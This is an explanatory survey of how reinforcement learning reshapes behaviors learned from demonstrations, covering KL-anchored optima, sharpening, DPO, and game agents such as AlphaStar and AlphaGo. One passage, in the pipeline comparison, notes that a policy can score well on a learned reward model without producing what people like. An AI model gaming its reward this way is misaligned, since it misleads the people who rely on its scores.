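# How reinforcement learning changes behavior learned from demonstrations: evidence from games, robots and language models

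## What are the two training stages, and what counts as a disposition?

Many AI systems learn to act in two stages. First they imitate recorded examples of people doing a task, such as playing StarCraft, steering a robot arm or writing answers to questions. Then reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, makes the actions that lead to higher scores more frequent. Developers use this order for game-playing programs, robots and today's chatbots. The second stage usually raises the score, as intended, but its effect on habits learned in the first stage is harder to predict. Some habits stay almost the same, while others disappear even though no one set out to remove them.

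### Imitation, reward and the anchor

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes an OpenAI agent that plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and turn them into tools. The agent uses a mouse and keyboard, as a person does, and acts twenty times a second. Its behavior comes from a policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. This agent's policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers, and the situation is whatever has appeared on the screen so far. In front of a tree, the policy might give attacking a 70% probability and divide the rest among walking, turning and opening menus. The agent draws its action from those probabilities, so it can act differently in the same situation.

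A demonstration is a record of what someone did in each situation, and behavioral cloning trains the policy to predict it. Baker and colleagues used about 70,000 hours of Minecraft video from the internet. These videos don't show which keys the players pressed, so the team recorded about 2,000 hours of paid players along with their key presses, and trained a second network on these recordings to fill in the key presses missing from the internet videos. Cloning then adjusts the policy to minimize the sum of −log π(a | o) over all recorded moments, where π(a | o) is the probability that the policy gives to the player's action a after the observations o. A recorded action that the policy gave a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum, and one it gave 1% adds 4.6. Nothing in the sum marks one action as better than another, so the policy also learns the players' common mistakes.

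Reinforcement learning supplies the missing judgment through a reward, a number that scores what happened. The Minecraft agent earned reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, a tool that usually takes skilled players more than twenty minutes to get. The agent needs wood, stone and iron along the way, and it has to smelt the iron by putting ore and fuel into a furnace to get ingots. After each batch of play, training raises the probability of actions that came before more reward than expected and lowers the probability of those that came before less. This learning is on-policy, meaning that it uses actions the current policy has just produced, so an action the policy never takes can't earn reward. In practice, agents imitate people first because an agent that starts from random key presses hardly ever gets its first log, which takes 60 attack actions in a row. The policy at the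 end of imitation is called the starting policy.

Developers often add an anchor, a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The usual penalty is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a new policy π and a starting policy π₀ in one situation it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / π₀(a) ),

with the sum running over all actions. Suppose that the agent stands at a furnace with ore and fuel in hand, and that the starting policy smelts with probability 10% and does something else with probability 90%. If training moves this to an even split, the divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9), about 0.51. If smelting drops to zero instead, the divergence is only ln(1/0.9), about 0.11. Measured in this direction, the penalty for losing a rare behavior is small.

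*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the full objective as the average reward minus β times the divergence. A larger β anchors the policy more tightly. If smelting is worth one point, the move from 10% to 50% raises the average reward by 0.4 points. At β = 0.1 the penalty for the move is 0.05, so the move raises the objective. At β = 1 the penalty is 0.51, so the policy scores higher by staying at 10% than by moving to 50%.

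### The same two stages in a language model

A language model is also a policy. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). Pretraining, the longest phase, teaches the network to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues documents and has no consistent tendency to answer questions. In Lambert's example, a base model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" may continue with the same question about Germany.

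Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is behavioral cloning applied to a pretrained language model, which learns to reproduce example responses. In its usual form, instruction tuning, each example pairs an instruction with a good answer. SFT uses the same loss as pretraining and the Minecraft agent's cloning, but developers count it only over the response.

Preference optimization comes next. A person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. In the classic version, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT model in 2022, a reward model is trained on these choices. The reward model is a network that gives each response a score r, and training fits the scores so that response A is picked over response B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). A response that scores one point higher than the other therefore has a 73% chance of being picked. Reinforcement learning then trains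 the language model to produce responses that score highly.

Developers do this with several algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples responses from the current model and compares the reward with the prediction of an extra network, the value function. It raises the probability of tokens that did better than predicted, and stops adjusting a token's probability once it has changed by more than a set fraction within one batch. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps that limit but drops the extra network. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and scores each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

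Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on stored pairs of responses. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against those of the starting policy. It needs neither a reward model nor fresh samples. Other models often wrote the stored responses, so DPO is off-policy by default.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) treats SFT followed by preference optimization as the standard pipeline, which is a fair sketch for many models. But developers have since added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer to a mathematics or coding problem is right, and many of those runs omit the KL penalty. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, the recipe for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, goes through SFT and reinforcement learning twice.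 *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes putting specialist models through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but replacing the later mixed reinforcement learning stage with distillation, in which one model learns to match the output of others. The two-stage picture remains useful because every reinforcement learning run starts from a policy produced by earlier training. *Limite 1B* (2026), which describes a small model, adopts the working assumption that SFT introduces capabilities and reinforcement learning sharpens them.

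### Tendencies and skills

A disposition is a property that a thing can have even when nothing is bringing it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a glass, which is fragile even while it stands unbroken on a shelf. A policy's disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across a class of situations, measured as a probability. A complete description of one would be "At a furnace with ore and fuel, the agent smelts 10% of the time." The 10% would mean little if the situation were left out. Baker and colleagues, for instance, counted 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play for the cloned agent, against 5.44 for skilled players. The agent's figure depends on both its tendency to craft and how often it had the wood to do so.

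A skill is what the agent can do when it tries. The simplest version of this idea is what philosophers call the conditional analysis, in which someone has the ability to do a thing if they would do it if they tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes general from specific ability. A trained tennis player miles from any court has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability, because they are in no position to serve. The cloned Minecraft agent may likewise have had a general ability to smelt iron but no chance to use it. Left to play, it never completed the sequence of steps that ends in smelting. But its training videos showed people using furnaces, and Baker and colleagues thought it might have "some latent ability" that would appear once the earlier steps were done.

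They could only suspect this, because nobody can directly observe what a network is able to do. Testers have to use indirect methods. They can give the agent the ore, the fuel and the furnace, or reward smelting for a short while and see how soon it appears. They can ask a language model to do a task, but the Minecraft agent took no instructions. They can also sample many attempts, though this tends to underrate skill at long tasks, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains. If a task has five independent steps and the policy gets each right 30% of the time, it completes the whole task in 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of attempts. At 70% per step, the figure is 17%. An agent that can sometimes do each step of smelting iron may therefore finish so rarely that it seems unable to do any of them.

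For language models, the same distinction is called capability versus propensity. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, distinguish the two formally. In their model, more capability never lowers the chance of success, whereas a propensity has an ideal range, and too much or too little of it can lower that chance. For example, a system that prefers red to blue has to choose the pot with more money. A slight preference is enough to make it take $100 from a red pot over $101 from a blue one, but it would need a far stronger preference to turn down $200 from the blue pot. They kept such questions easy so that a wrong answer would indicate the propensity rather than a lack of skill. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, have since extended the method to 28 propensities, including risk aversion and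 altruism.

Bhatia and colleagues measure dispositions with plain averages. To find a model's disposition on immigration, for example, they ask it 50 questions on the topic, sample five responses to each, and have another model estimate how likely each response is to support, oppose or stay neutral. The mean probability of support is the same kind of number as the 10% at the furnace. It is easy to interpret, but it depends on which 50 questions the researchers chose.

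### Four fates of a behavior

Suppose the agent that smelts 10% of the time at a stocked furnace is then trained with reinforcement learning. If it still smelts about 10% of the time afterward, it has kept the behavior. Small differences can be due to chance, so with 100 trials before and 100 after, a change from 10 smelts to 14 would not show that the behavior had changed. Bhatia and colleagues call the difference between the probabilities before and after reinforcement learning the drift magnitude.

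Training may instead sharpen the behavior, moving probability onto smelting and away from something else the policy used to do. A single success rate can miss this loss, so researchers often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a single task with success probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose an agent starts with a 10% chance of success at each of two furnace tasks, smelting iron and cooking meat, and training raises iron to 90% but drops meat to zero. Average success on the first attempt rises from 10% to 45%, but average success within 50 attempts falls from over 99% to 50%. Wang and colleagues give this explanation for the drop in pass@k that some researchers have found after reinforcement learning, and they call the loss on the neglected tasks capability erosion.

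A fall in the rate of smelting has two possible causes. The agent has forgotten smelting if the behavior faded while it was being trained on something else and no reward counted against smelting. Smelting has been trained away if episodes with it earned less reward than episodes without it. The rate alone can't distinguish these cases, so researchers need to check whether smelting occurred during training and what reward followed. A second run that differs only in making smelting neutral to the reward gives better evidence, because any loss that remains can't come from a penalty. Researchers often lack this evidence. Baker and colleagues inferred forgetting because their agent stopped progressing when they removed the anchor, but they didn't test the lost skills one by one. Brief retraining is another check. If smelting returns after a handful of rewarded episodes, the agent had kept much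 of the skill despite losing the disposition to use it.

It is hard to show that a behavior never occurs. By a rule of thumb called the rule of three, a behavior that never appears in n independent trials may still have a true rate of up to about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 2,500 episodes of play, that limit is 0.12%. The Minecraft agent's reinforcement learning ran for roughly 1.3 million episodes, so a behavior that occurred at that rate could have appeared about 1,500 times for the reward to act on.

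### How the two pipelines correspond

The Minecraft agent and the chatbot now line up part by part.

| Part | Game or robot | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Recorded play or robot control | Instruction data |
| First stage | Behavioral cloning | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Starting policy | Imitation policy | SFT model |
| Source of reward | Game score or task success | Reward model or judged pairs |
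| Second stage | Reinforcement learning | Preference optimization |
| Anchor | Penalty for leaving the imitation policy | Penalty for leaving the SFT model |

Some rows fit better than others. A game score is the goal itself, while a reward model is a learned guess at what people like, and a policy can score well on that guess without producing what people like. A game agent that stops smelting never reaches the situations that require iron, so losing one habit also prevents it from practicing many others, whereas in standard preference optimization, Lambert notes, the next prompt comes from a fixed dataset regardless of what the model has just written. The SFT model has also gone through a pretraining phase far larger than its demonstrations, which many game agents lack; for the Minecraft agent, pretraining and cloning were the same phase. The central question is whether the pairing holds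 well enough, despite these differences, for results from games and robots to predict what preference optimization does to instruction-tuned behavior.

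## What should reinforcement learning do to a learned behavior, in theory?

In any one situation, the objective of average reward minus β times the KL divergence has an exact solution, which has the same form for a Minecraft agent and a chatbot. The solution gives the probability that each behavior would have if training fully optimized the objective. Real training often stops well short of that point, especially for rare behaviors.

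### The anchored optimum

Write r(a) for the reward of action a. The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(a) · r(a) − β · Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / π₀(a) ).

Now define a distribution π* that multiplies each starting probability by exp(r(a)/β) and divides by a constant Z, so that the results add up to one:

π*(a) = π₀(a) · exp( r(a)/β ) / Z.

Rearranging gives r(a) = β · ln(π*(a)/π₀(a)) + β · ln Z. Putting this in place of the reward makes π₀ cancel, which leaves

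J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes this proof as a known result. Agents for the board game Diplomacy plan their moves with the same exponential rule.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, the standard way to update beliefs on evidence. The starting policy is the prior belief, π* is the updated belief, and exp(r/β) is the evidence, which is stronger when β is small. On this reading, an anchored policy keeps so much of its past behavior because updating never gives probability to a response that started at exactly zero, and finite evidence never reduces a nonzero probability to zero. Without the anchor,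 the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even with a reward that captured human preferences perfectly.

Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another cancels Z. If smelting at the furnace earns Δ more than anything else the agent might do there, training therefore multiplies the odds of smelting, p/(1 − p), by exp(Δ/β). For Δ = 1, the results are:

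| β | Factor on the odds | Favored, from 10% | Favored, from 1% | Disfavored, from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% | 2.7% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% | 7% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.96% | 99.6% | 0.04% |

The starting policy still has a large effect at β = 0.5, where a behavior that began at 90% remains the more common one despite earning less reward, but it has hardly any effect at β = 0.1. Reward and β enter the formula only as the ratio Δ/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and a value of β means little without the scale of the reward.

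Behaviors with equal rewards keep their relative proportions. If the agent burns coal twice as often as wood and both earn the same reward, it will still do so after training. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in standard preference data barely differ in political stance, so Δ for a stance is close to zero and the formula predicts little change.

When a behavior covers many actions with different rewards, its odds against another behavior are multiplied by the ratio of the two behaviors' averages of exp(r/β), taken under the starting policy. High rewards dominate these averages. For example, with β = 0.5, one style of answer might always get a reward of 1, while another gets 0 half the time and 1.8 the other half. The second style has the lower average reward, 0.9, but its odds against the first are multiplied by about 2.5.

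The exponential form also depends on the direction of the divergence. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum for a penalty on KL(π₀ ‖ π) instead. The new probability is β · π₀(a) / (λ − r(a)), where the constant λ makes the probabilities add up to one. With Δ = 1 and β = 0.5, a favored behavior rises from 1% to 51%, compared with 7% in the table. At β = 0.1, it rises to only 90%, which leaves the other behavior at about 10%, compared with 0.4% under the usual penalty.

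In either direction, the anchor works against a tendency created by the reward objective itself. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse onto a few outcomes to maximizing average reward, which the KL term "merely opposes". *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies rewards from an unreliable checker. In its model, training without an anchor drives the share of bad answers to 0% or 100%, while with any anchor the share settles at a single stable level in between.

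### When training sharpens

The odds formula does not favor behaviors for already being common, but theories of sharpening add that tendency. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) separates this effect from the effect of reward by making the new probability proportional to π₀(a)^α · exp(r(a)/β). With α = 1, this is the anchored optimum. With α above 1, probability also shifts toward behaviors that were already more likely. At α = 2 and with no reward, a behavior at 10% falls to 1.2%, because squaring turns odds of 1 to 9 into 1 to 81. Adding a reward advantage of 1 at β = 0.5 brings it back only to 8.4%, so a behavior that the reward favors can still end up rarer than it began.

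Letting a model reward itself can produce such an exponent. If the reward is the logarithm of the model's own starting probability and β = 1, then exp(r/β) is π₀, and the optimum is proportional to π₀ squared. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) studies distributions of this kind because several analyses have found that reasoning gains from reinforcement learning resemble the effect of such sharpening. It is still unclear how much of the gain comes from sharpening and how much from the task reward.

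In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) attribute sharpening to maximizing average reward. Raising the success rate from 90% to 100% on an easy problem increases the average as much as raising it from 0% to 10% on a hard one. The first is usually easier for a language model, which only has to put more probability on solutions it already produces. They also solved the anchored objective with pass@k as the reward. The optimum keeps its exponential form, but the anchor's strength changes from β to β / (k(1 − p*)^(k−1)), where p* is the final success rate on the problem, so it now varies between problems.

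The change is large even for k = 4. At β = 0.5, ordinary training would raise the success rate on a hard problem from 1% to 7% and on an easy one from 90% to 98.5%. Training on pass@4 would raise the rate on the hard problem to 24% and leave the easy one at about 90%. In experiments on mathematics and code, Matrenok and colleagues could control the amount of sharpening by changing k.

When reinforcement learning concentrates behavior, it can favor different strategies on different problems. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports this for strategies found in the pretraining data. An average over all problems would hide the effect, because a strategy can become rarer overall while becoming standard on the problems that suit it.

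### How fast a rare behavior moves

The optimum is only an endpoint, and the time it takes to get there depends on the algorithm. Take plain policy gradient, which moves each adjustable number in the direction that raises average reward, at a speed proportional to the effect. Suppose there are two actions and one adjustable number z, the log-odds of the better action, so that p = 1/(1 + e^−z). A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. The gradient of the reward is therefore Δp(1 − p), and z moves at that speed. The probability in turn moves p(1 − p) times as fast as z, which gives

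dp/dt = Δ · p² · (1 − p)².

Time here is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. With Δ = 1 and no anchor, reaching 50% takes about 13 units when starting from 10%, 108 from 1% and 1,013 from 0.1%. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) uses a separate number for each action, which halves these times but doesn't change the pattern.

The delay occurs because the policy seldom samples a rare action. When it does, the update is large. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) shows that the update to the chosen action grows with 1 − p, where p is the action's probability.

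Punishment slows down in the same way. At Δ = 1, a disfavored behavior falls from 90% to 10% in 27 units of time, but takes another 95 units to reach 1% and 905 more to reach 0.1%. So the behavior can fade quickly while it is common, then remain at a low level for most of the run, too rare to show up in a short test.

In a two-response model, *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that GRPO doesn't change the policy until some group contains both a success and a failure. With eight responses per group and a success rate of 0.1%, this takes about 125 visits to the prompt on average. At a 10% success rate, it takes fewer than two. The paper's own language-model runs went through the training prompts only three times. Learning on similar prompts can shorten the wait, but the two-response model doesn't include this effect.

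Adding an anchor doesn't speed up the start. The speed of z becomes p(1 − p) · (Δ − β(z − z₀)), where z₀ is the starting log-odds. z stops moving once it has risen by Δ/β, which matches the odds formula, but the factor p(1 − p) still slows it until then. At β = 0.1, a behavior that starts at 1% has an optimum of 99.6% but takes more than 108 units of time to reach even 50%.

With three or more actions, a second-best action can slow the learning of the best one. Mei and Osband tested actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. Plain policy gradient changes the score behind each action's probability in proportion to that probability times the action's advantage over the average reward, so the second-best action's score initially rises 4.4 times as fast as the best action's. The policy needed more than 7,000 steps to escape the resulting plateau. *On-Policy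 and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) constructs problems in which such a plateau lengthens in proportion to the number of actions.

The same rule can concentrate a policy on one of several behaviors that earn identical rewards. Suppose an agent has two methods that always succeed, which it uses 30% and 10% of the time, and it fails the other 60%. The more common method is reinforced more often, so the gap between the two widens. By the time failures are down to 1%, the agent uses the more common method 95% of the time, and its use of the other has fallen from 10% to 4% even though that method never failed.

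The change is smaller in *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which proves that, under certain conditions, policy gradient with a success-or-failure reward ends at the successful policy closest in KL divergence to the starting one. In the example, that policy would split 75% to 25% between the methods, keeping their original ratio. The proof treats training as repeated projection, in which each round keeps the successful samples, fits the policy to them, and samples again. Small gradient steps on separate parameters change the policy differently, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will preserve a less common method.

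Natural policy gradient, which adjusts each step for how sensitive the probabilities are, largely removes the slowdown. The log-odds then rise at a constant speed Δ, and reaching 50% takes 2.2 units from 10% and only 6.9 from 0.1%. These times assume exact gradients. An agent that estimates gradients from samples still has to encounter the behavior first. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) shows that k such steps of size η are equivalent to an exponential reweighting of strength ηk. With fixed rewards, stopping when ηk = 1/β therefore gives the same policy as an anchor of strength β. Consistent with this, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that in practice explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping once the divergence reaches a set limit. PPO and GRPO clip and rescale the plain gradient, so neither set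 of times applies to them exactly.

### What the formula leaves out

The derivation treats each situation separately, as if training could set every probability freely. A neural network uses the same weights in all situations, so a change made for one carries over to others. Suppose that raising a certain weight adds 2 to the log-odds of opening a furnace when the agent holds iron ore, which raises the probability from 10% to 45%. If the same change adds 1 to the log-odds when the agent holds raw meat, the probability there rises from 10% to 23%. If it subtracts 1 when a monster is near, the probability there falls from 10% to 4%. These last two changes can happen even if the reward never applied to those situations.

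The anchor penalty offers limited protection because developers compute it only on situations that come up in training. If the agent never reaches a stocked furnace, neither the reward nor the penalty depends on what it would do there, so it can lose the skill without anyone noticing. Even in situations that do come up, the penalty for losing a rare habit is very small.

Reinforcement learning can also change behaviors that don't affect the reward. At the ideal optimum these behaviors stay the same, but in a finite sample the higher-reward responses may happen to be longer or more formal, and the update reinforces those traits along with whatever earned the reward. *Select and Improve* cites earlier work in which even spurious rewards amplified behaviors from pretraining. So a change in behavior after reinforcement learning is weak evidence that the reward favored that change.

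Penalizing departures from the starting policy can also slow or prevent learning, even when the demonstrated actions are reasonable. A cloned policy may be severely overconfident in situations that its demonstrations hardly cover, which makes the penalty enormous. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested this by holding a cloned policy's average action fixed, at a level that earned 60% of the best possible performance, and narrowing the spread of actions around it. As the spread approached zero, the penalty and the gradients exploded, and training became unstable.

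### Why DPO is different

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, obtained DPO by using the anchored optimum in reverse. If a policy is the optimum for some reward, that reward must be β · ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) plus a constant for the prompt. The chance that a rater picks response w over response l depends only on the difference between their rewards, so the constant cancels:

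P(w over l) = σ( β · ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β · ln(π(l)/π₀(l)) ), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

DPO adjusts π to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. If raters pick w over l 73% of the time, the reward gap between them is 1. At β = 0.5, the best fit then multiplies the odds of w against l by 7.4, the same factor as in anchored reinforcement learning.

DPO reaches the same result through a different update. With only two responses, the push on the log-odds of response w is β · (P − σ(βu)), where P is the share of raters who pick w and u is how far its log-odds have already risen. With β = 0.5 and P = 0.73, the push starts at 0.5 · (0.73 − 0.5), or about 0.12, whether w began at 10% or at 0.1%. The formula has no term for w's current probability, so the argument that rare behaviors hardly move doesn't apply to DPO.

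The result depends instead on whether the stored pairs contain the behavior. If the starting policy wrote both responses in each pair, a behavior that appears in 10% of its responses would be compared with its alternative in 18% of pairs, and one that appears in 0.1% of responses in only 0.2% of pairs. If another model wrote the responses, every pair could contain a behavior that the policy almost never shows.

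Each pair also constrains only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. Suppose the preferred response starts at 10% and the rejected one at 40%. DPO could satisfy the pair by reducing them to 2% and 1.1%, which raises the ratio by the required factor of 7.4 but moves 47 percentage points of probability to responses outside the pair. On-policy training would sample those other responses and score them with the reward model, a correction that DPO lacks.

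*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves this weakness formally. DPO can guarantee a good policy only if the data cover every response that any candidate policy might produce. Anchored on-policy training needs coverage only near the starting policy, provided the reward model's scores are bounded. In the paper's counterexample, DPO can fit the data well and still give probability to a response that the starting policy never produces, which makes the KL divergence infinite. Real language models give every response some probability, so the divergence stays finite, but it can be large. In a summarization test with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, DPO reached a divergence of 44.9. Adding a KL penalty on fresh samples reduced it to 27.1 and raised the win rate from 42% to 46%.

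Even with broad coverage, DPO can lower the average reward, because a network can't represent every possible policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three equally likely responses worth 2, 3 and 1 points. The policy has a single adjustable number, so it can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. If nearly all the pairs compare the first response with the third, DPO makes the first more likely. At β = 2, the probability of the second response, which is the best one, falls from 33% to 19%, and the average reward drops from 2 to 1.88. The result depends on how often each pair appears, even with unlimited and error-free data.

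*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods share the same optima, whatever the coverage, if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum. Song and colleagues' separation still holds because they bound the reward model's scores, while DPO's implied rewards are unbounded. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) finds that either method can perform better, depending on what the reward model and the policy can represent. In one of its constructions, even a version of DPO that draws new pairs from the current policy can't close the gap.

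Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem about staying close to the starting policy assumes that the policy learns from its own samples, so it does not cover DPO on stored pairs. In their experiments, SimPO, another method that learns from stored pairs, moved the policy about as far as SFT did. However, on-policy sampling may not be the main reason reinforcement learning tends to score higher. Swamy and colleagues used the DPO loss for both online and offline training on a summarization task. They found more support for the explanation that judging a summary is easier than writing one, so a simple learned reward narrows the search for a good policy.

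## How much human play survives in strategy-game agents?

Several of the strongest game-playing agents learned first from recorded human games and then from reinforcement learning. Their developers often ran ablations, which are tests with one part of the method removed, to help separate the contribution of a human starting policy from that of an anchor. They usually measured strength, in games won or points scored. Some teams also measured similarity to human play by counting how often the agent's most likely move matched the person's in human games it had never seen. An agent can become stronger without playing less like a human, so the two measurements should be considered separately.

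### StarCraft: keeping strategies in practice

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time. Each plays one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units. A player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a game takes thousands of steps. In 2019 DeepMind's agent AlphaStar reached a higher rating than 99.8% of ranked human players. Its training used human games in three ways, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

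DeepMind first trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft II agent, to imitate 971,000 replays by players in the top 22%, then fine-tuned it on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. From each replay, DeepMind also extracted a summary of the player's strategy, called z, which lists the first 20 buildings and units in order and records which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. The policy received z as an extra input, so changing z could change its strategy. Before any reinforcement learning, this imitation policy ranked above 84% of human players.

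In the next stage, the agent earned +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It could also earn reward for following a z, the build order and list of units and buildings taken from a sampled human game. This reward depended on how many edits would turn the agent's build order into the human one, and on how much its units and buildings differed from those on the list. Each type of strategy reward was active a quarter of the time. Throughout training, the agent was also pulled toward the imitation policy.

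Vinyals and colleagues added these extra terms to address an exploration problem. For example, an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units might handle air units clumsily at first and lose. If winning were the only reward, training would discourage air units before the agent had learned to control them. The human games keep such strategies in use long enough for the agent to improve at them.

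The ablation compares five versions by Elo, a rating in which a larger gap means a higher chance of winning:

| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None, reinforcement learning only | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the anchor | 1,400 |
| The same, with the anchor and strategy statistics | 1,540 |

On this scale a bot that never acts has a rating of 0, and the game's built-in "very easy" opponent has 418. Reinforcement learning without human data therefore produced an agent weaker than the "very easy" opponent. Starting from the imitation policy produced a much stronger agent, but the reinforcement learning that followed added only 84 points to the imitation policy's rating, a gap at which the lower-rated agent still wins roughly four games in ten. Adding the anchor raised the rating by another 380 points. These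 runs used one map, one race and 10 billion steps, so the gaps might differ in a full-length run.

The ratings measure only strength, and an agent might need its anchor to human play early in training yet finish with little of that play left. There is weaker evidence about how much remained. AlphaStar's interface let it select units anywhere on the map, which is harder for people, but it didn't seem to exploit this ability. Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to habits it had learned from people. If they are right, a human limitation survived reinforcement learning, but the evidence is the impression of a professional player who worked with the team.

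Much less human play survived in later work at the Chinese company Tencent. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) followed AlphaStar's method for games between two Zerg players, at about one-fiftieth of its processing speed. Its agents also started from imitation, received the strategy rewards a quarter of the time, and had an anchor, though only for the first four minutes of each match. Within five days, the whole population of agents had settled on five main units and gradually stopped using the others. An earlier 20-day run had ended with a similar mix.

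The main agent's opening moves also drifted away from the human openings that it earned reward for copying. When Han and colleagues kept the strategy rewards active all the time, the drift nearly stopped, but over two days of training the agent improved much more slowly. They went back to the weaker setting. The input z had once selected among human styles of play, but by the end of the full run, changing it hardly affected the agent's strategy.

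A small computing budget may explain part of this loss, but AlphaStar's own games suggest a similar narrowing. Han and colleagues counted the units in its published matches against people and found that its Zerg agent built only four types of fighting or support unit against other Zerg players. It used a few others against the other two races. Han and colleagues suggest that good play between two Zerg players may not require much variety. If so, the reward would have favored the narrowing.

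To restore variety, they fine-tuned six copies of the imitation policy on human replays that featured particular units or tactics, and used these copies as starting points for new opponents. Along with other changes, including hand-written rules for a few critical moments, this produced a population that used far more varied units. AlphaStar's training had also repeatedly brought back human strategies, because some of the opponents in its population were periodically reset to the imitation policy.

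### Go: a stronger player, a worse source of candidate moves

The Go program AlphaGo is a cleaner example of reinforcement learning without an anchor. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a policy network on 30 million positions from online games, and it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time. They copied its weights into a second network and trained that one by policy gradient on games against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing.

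Reinforcement learning clearly made the policy stronger in head-to-head play. The reinforcement-trained policy won more than 80% of its games against the imitation policy and 85% against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time. The best earlier network trained purely by imitation had won only 11% of its games against Pachi.

But AlphaGo searches ahead instead of simply playing the move its policy rates most probable. At each position in the search, it tries the move with the highest sum of estimated value and a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy's probability for that move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The bonus directs the search first to moves with high policy probability, then to others.

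Silver and colleagues found that the search worked better when its move probabilities, P, came from the imitation policy than when they came from the stronger policy trained with reinforcement learning. Their explanation is that people "select a diverse beam of promising moves", while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Suppose two moves have equal estimated values. If the imitation policy gives them probabilities of 40% and 30%, the search has to try the first move only once before the second has a larger bonus. If reinforcement learning has changed the probabilities to 97% and 2%, the search has to try the first move about 48 times. It will therefore take much longer to find the alternative when the move with the highest probability is a mistake.

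They offered this reason as a presumption and didn't report measuring diversity, but it fits the tendency of plain policy gradient to concentrate on one of several good actions. AlphaGo's value network, which estimates who will win from a given position, worked better in the search when it learned from games played by the reinforcement-trained policy. The second stage of training thus improved AlphaGo's evaluation of positions but made its policy a worse source of candidate moves. The win rate between the two policies would not have shown that the candidates got worse.

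### Diplomacy: when other players expect human moves

An agent can win at StarCraft or Go without its opponent's cooperation, but in Diplomacy, coordinating moves with other players is almost essential to winning. Seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for 34 supply centers. They write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. A unit can support an attack by another player's unit, but the support is wasted unless that player orders exactly the attack the supporter expected. In the no-press version, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through moves and rely on shared conventions about what a move means.

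Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, doesn't reliably find human conventions. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road pass safely if both steer left or both steer right. A population of agents could learn to steer left and never collide with each other. But among people who steer right 95% of the time, one of these agents would collide in 95% of its encounters. Both conventions earn a perfect score in self-play, so training can settle on either one.

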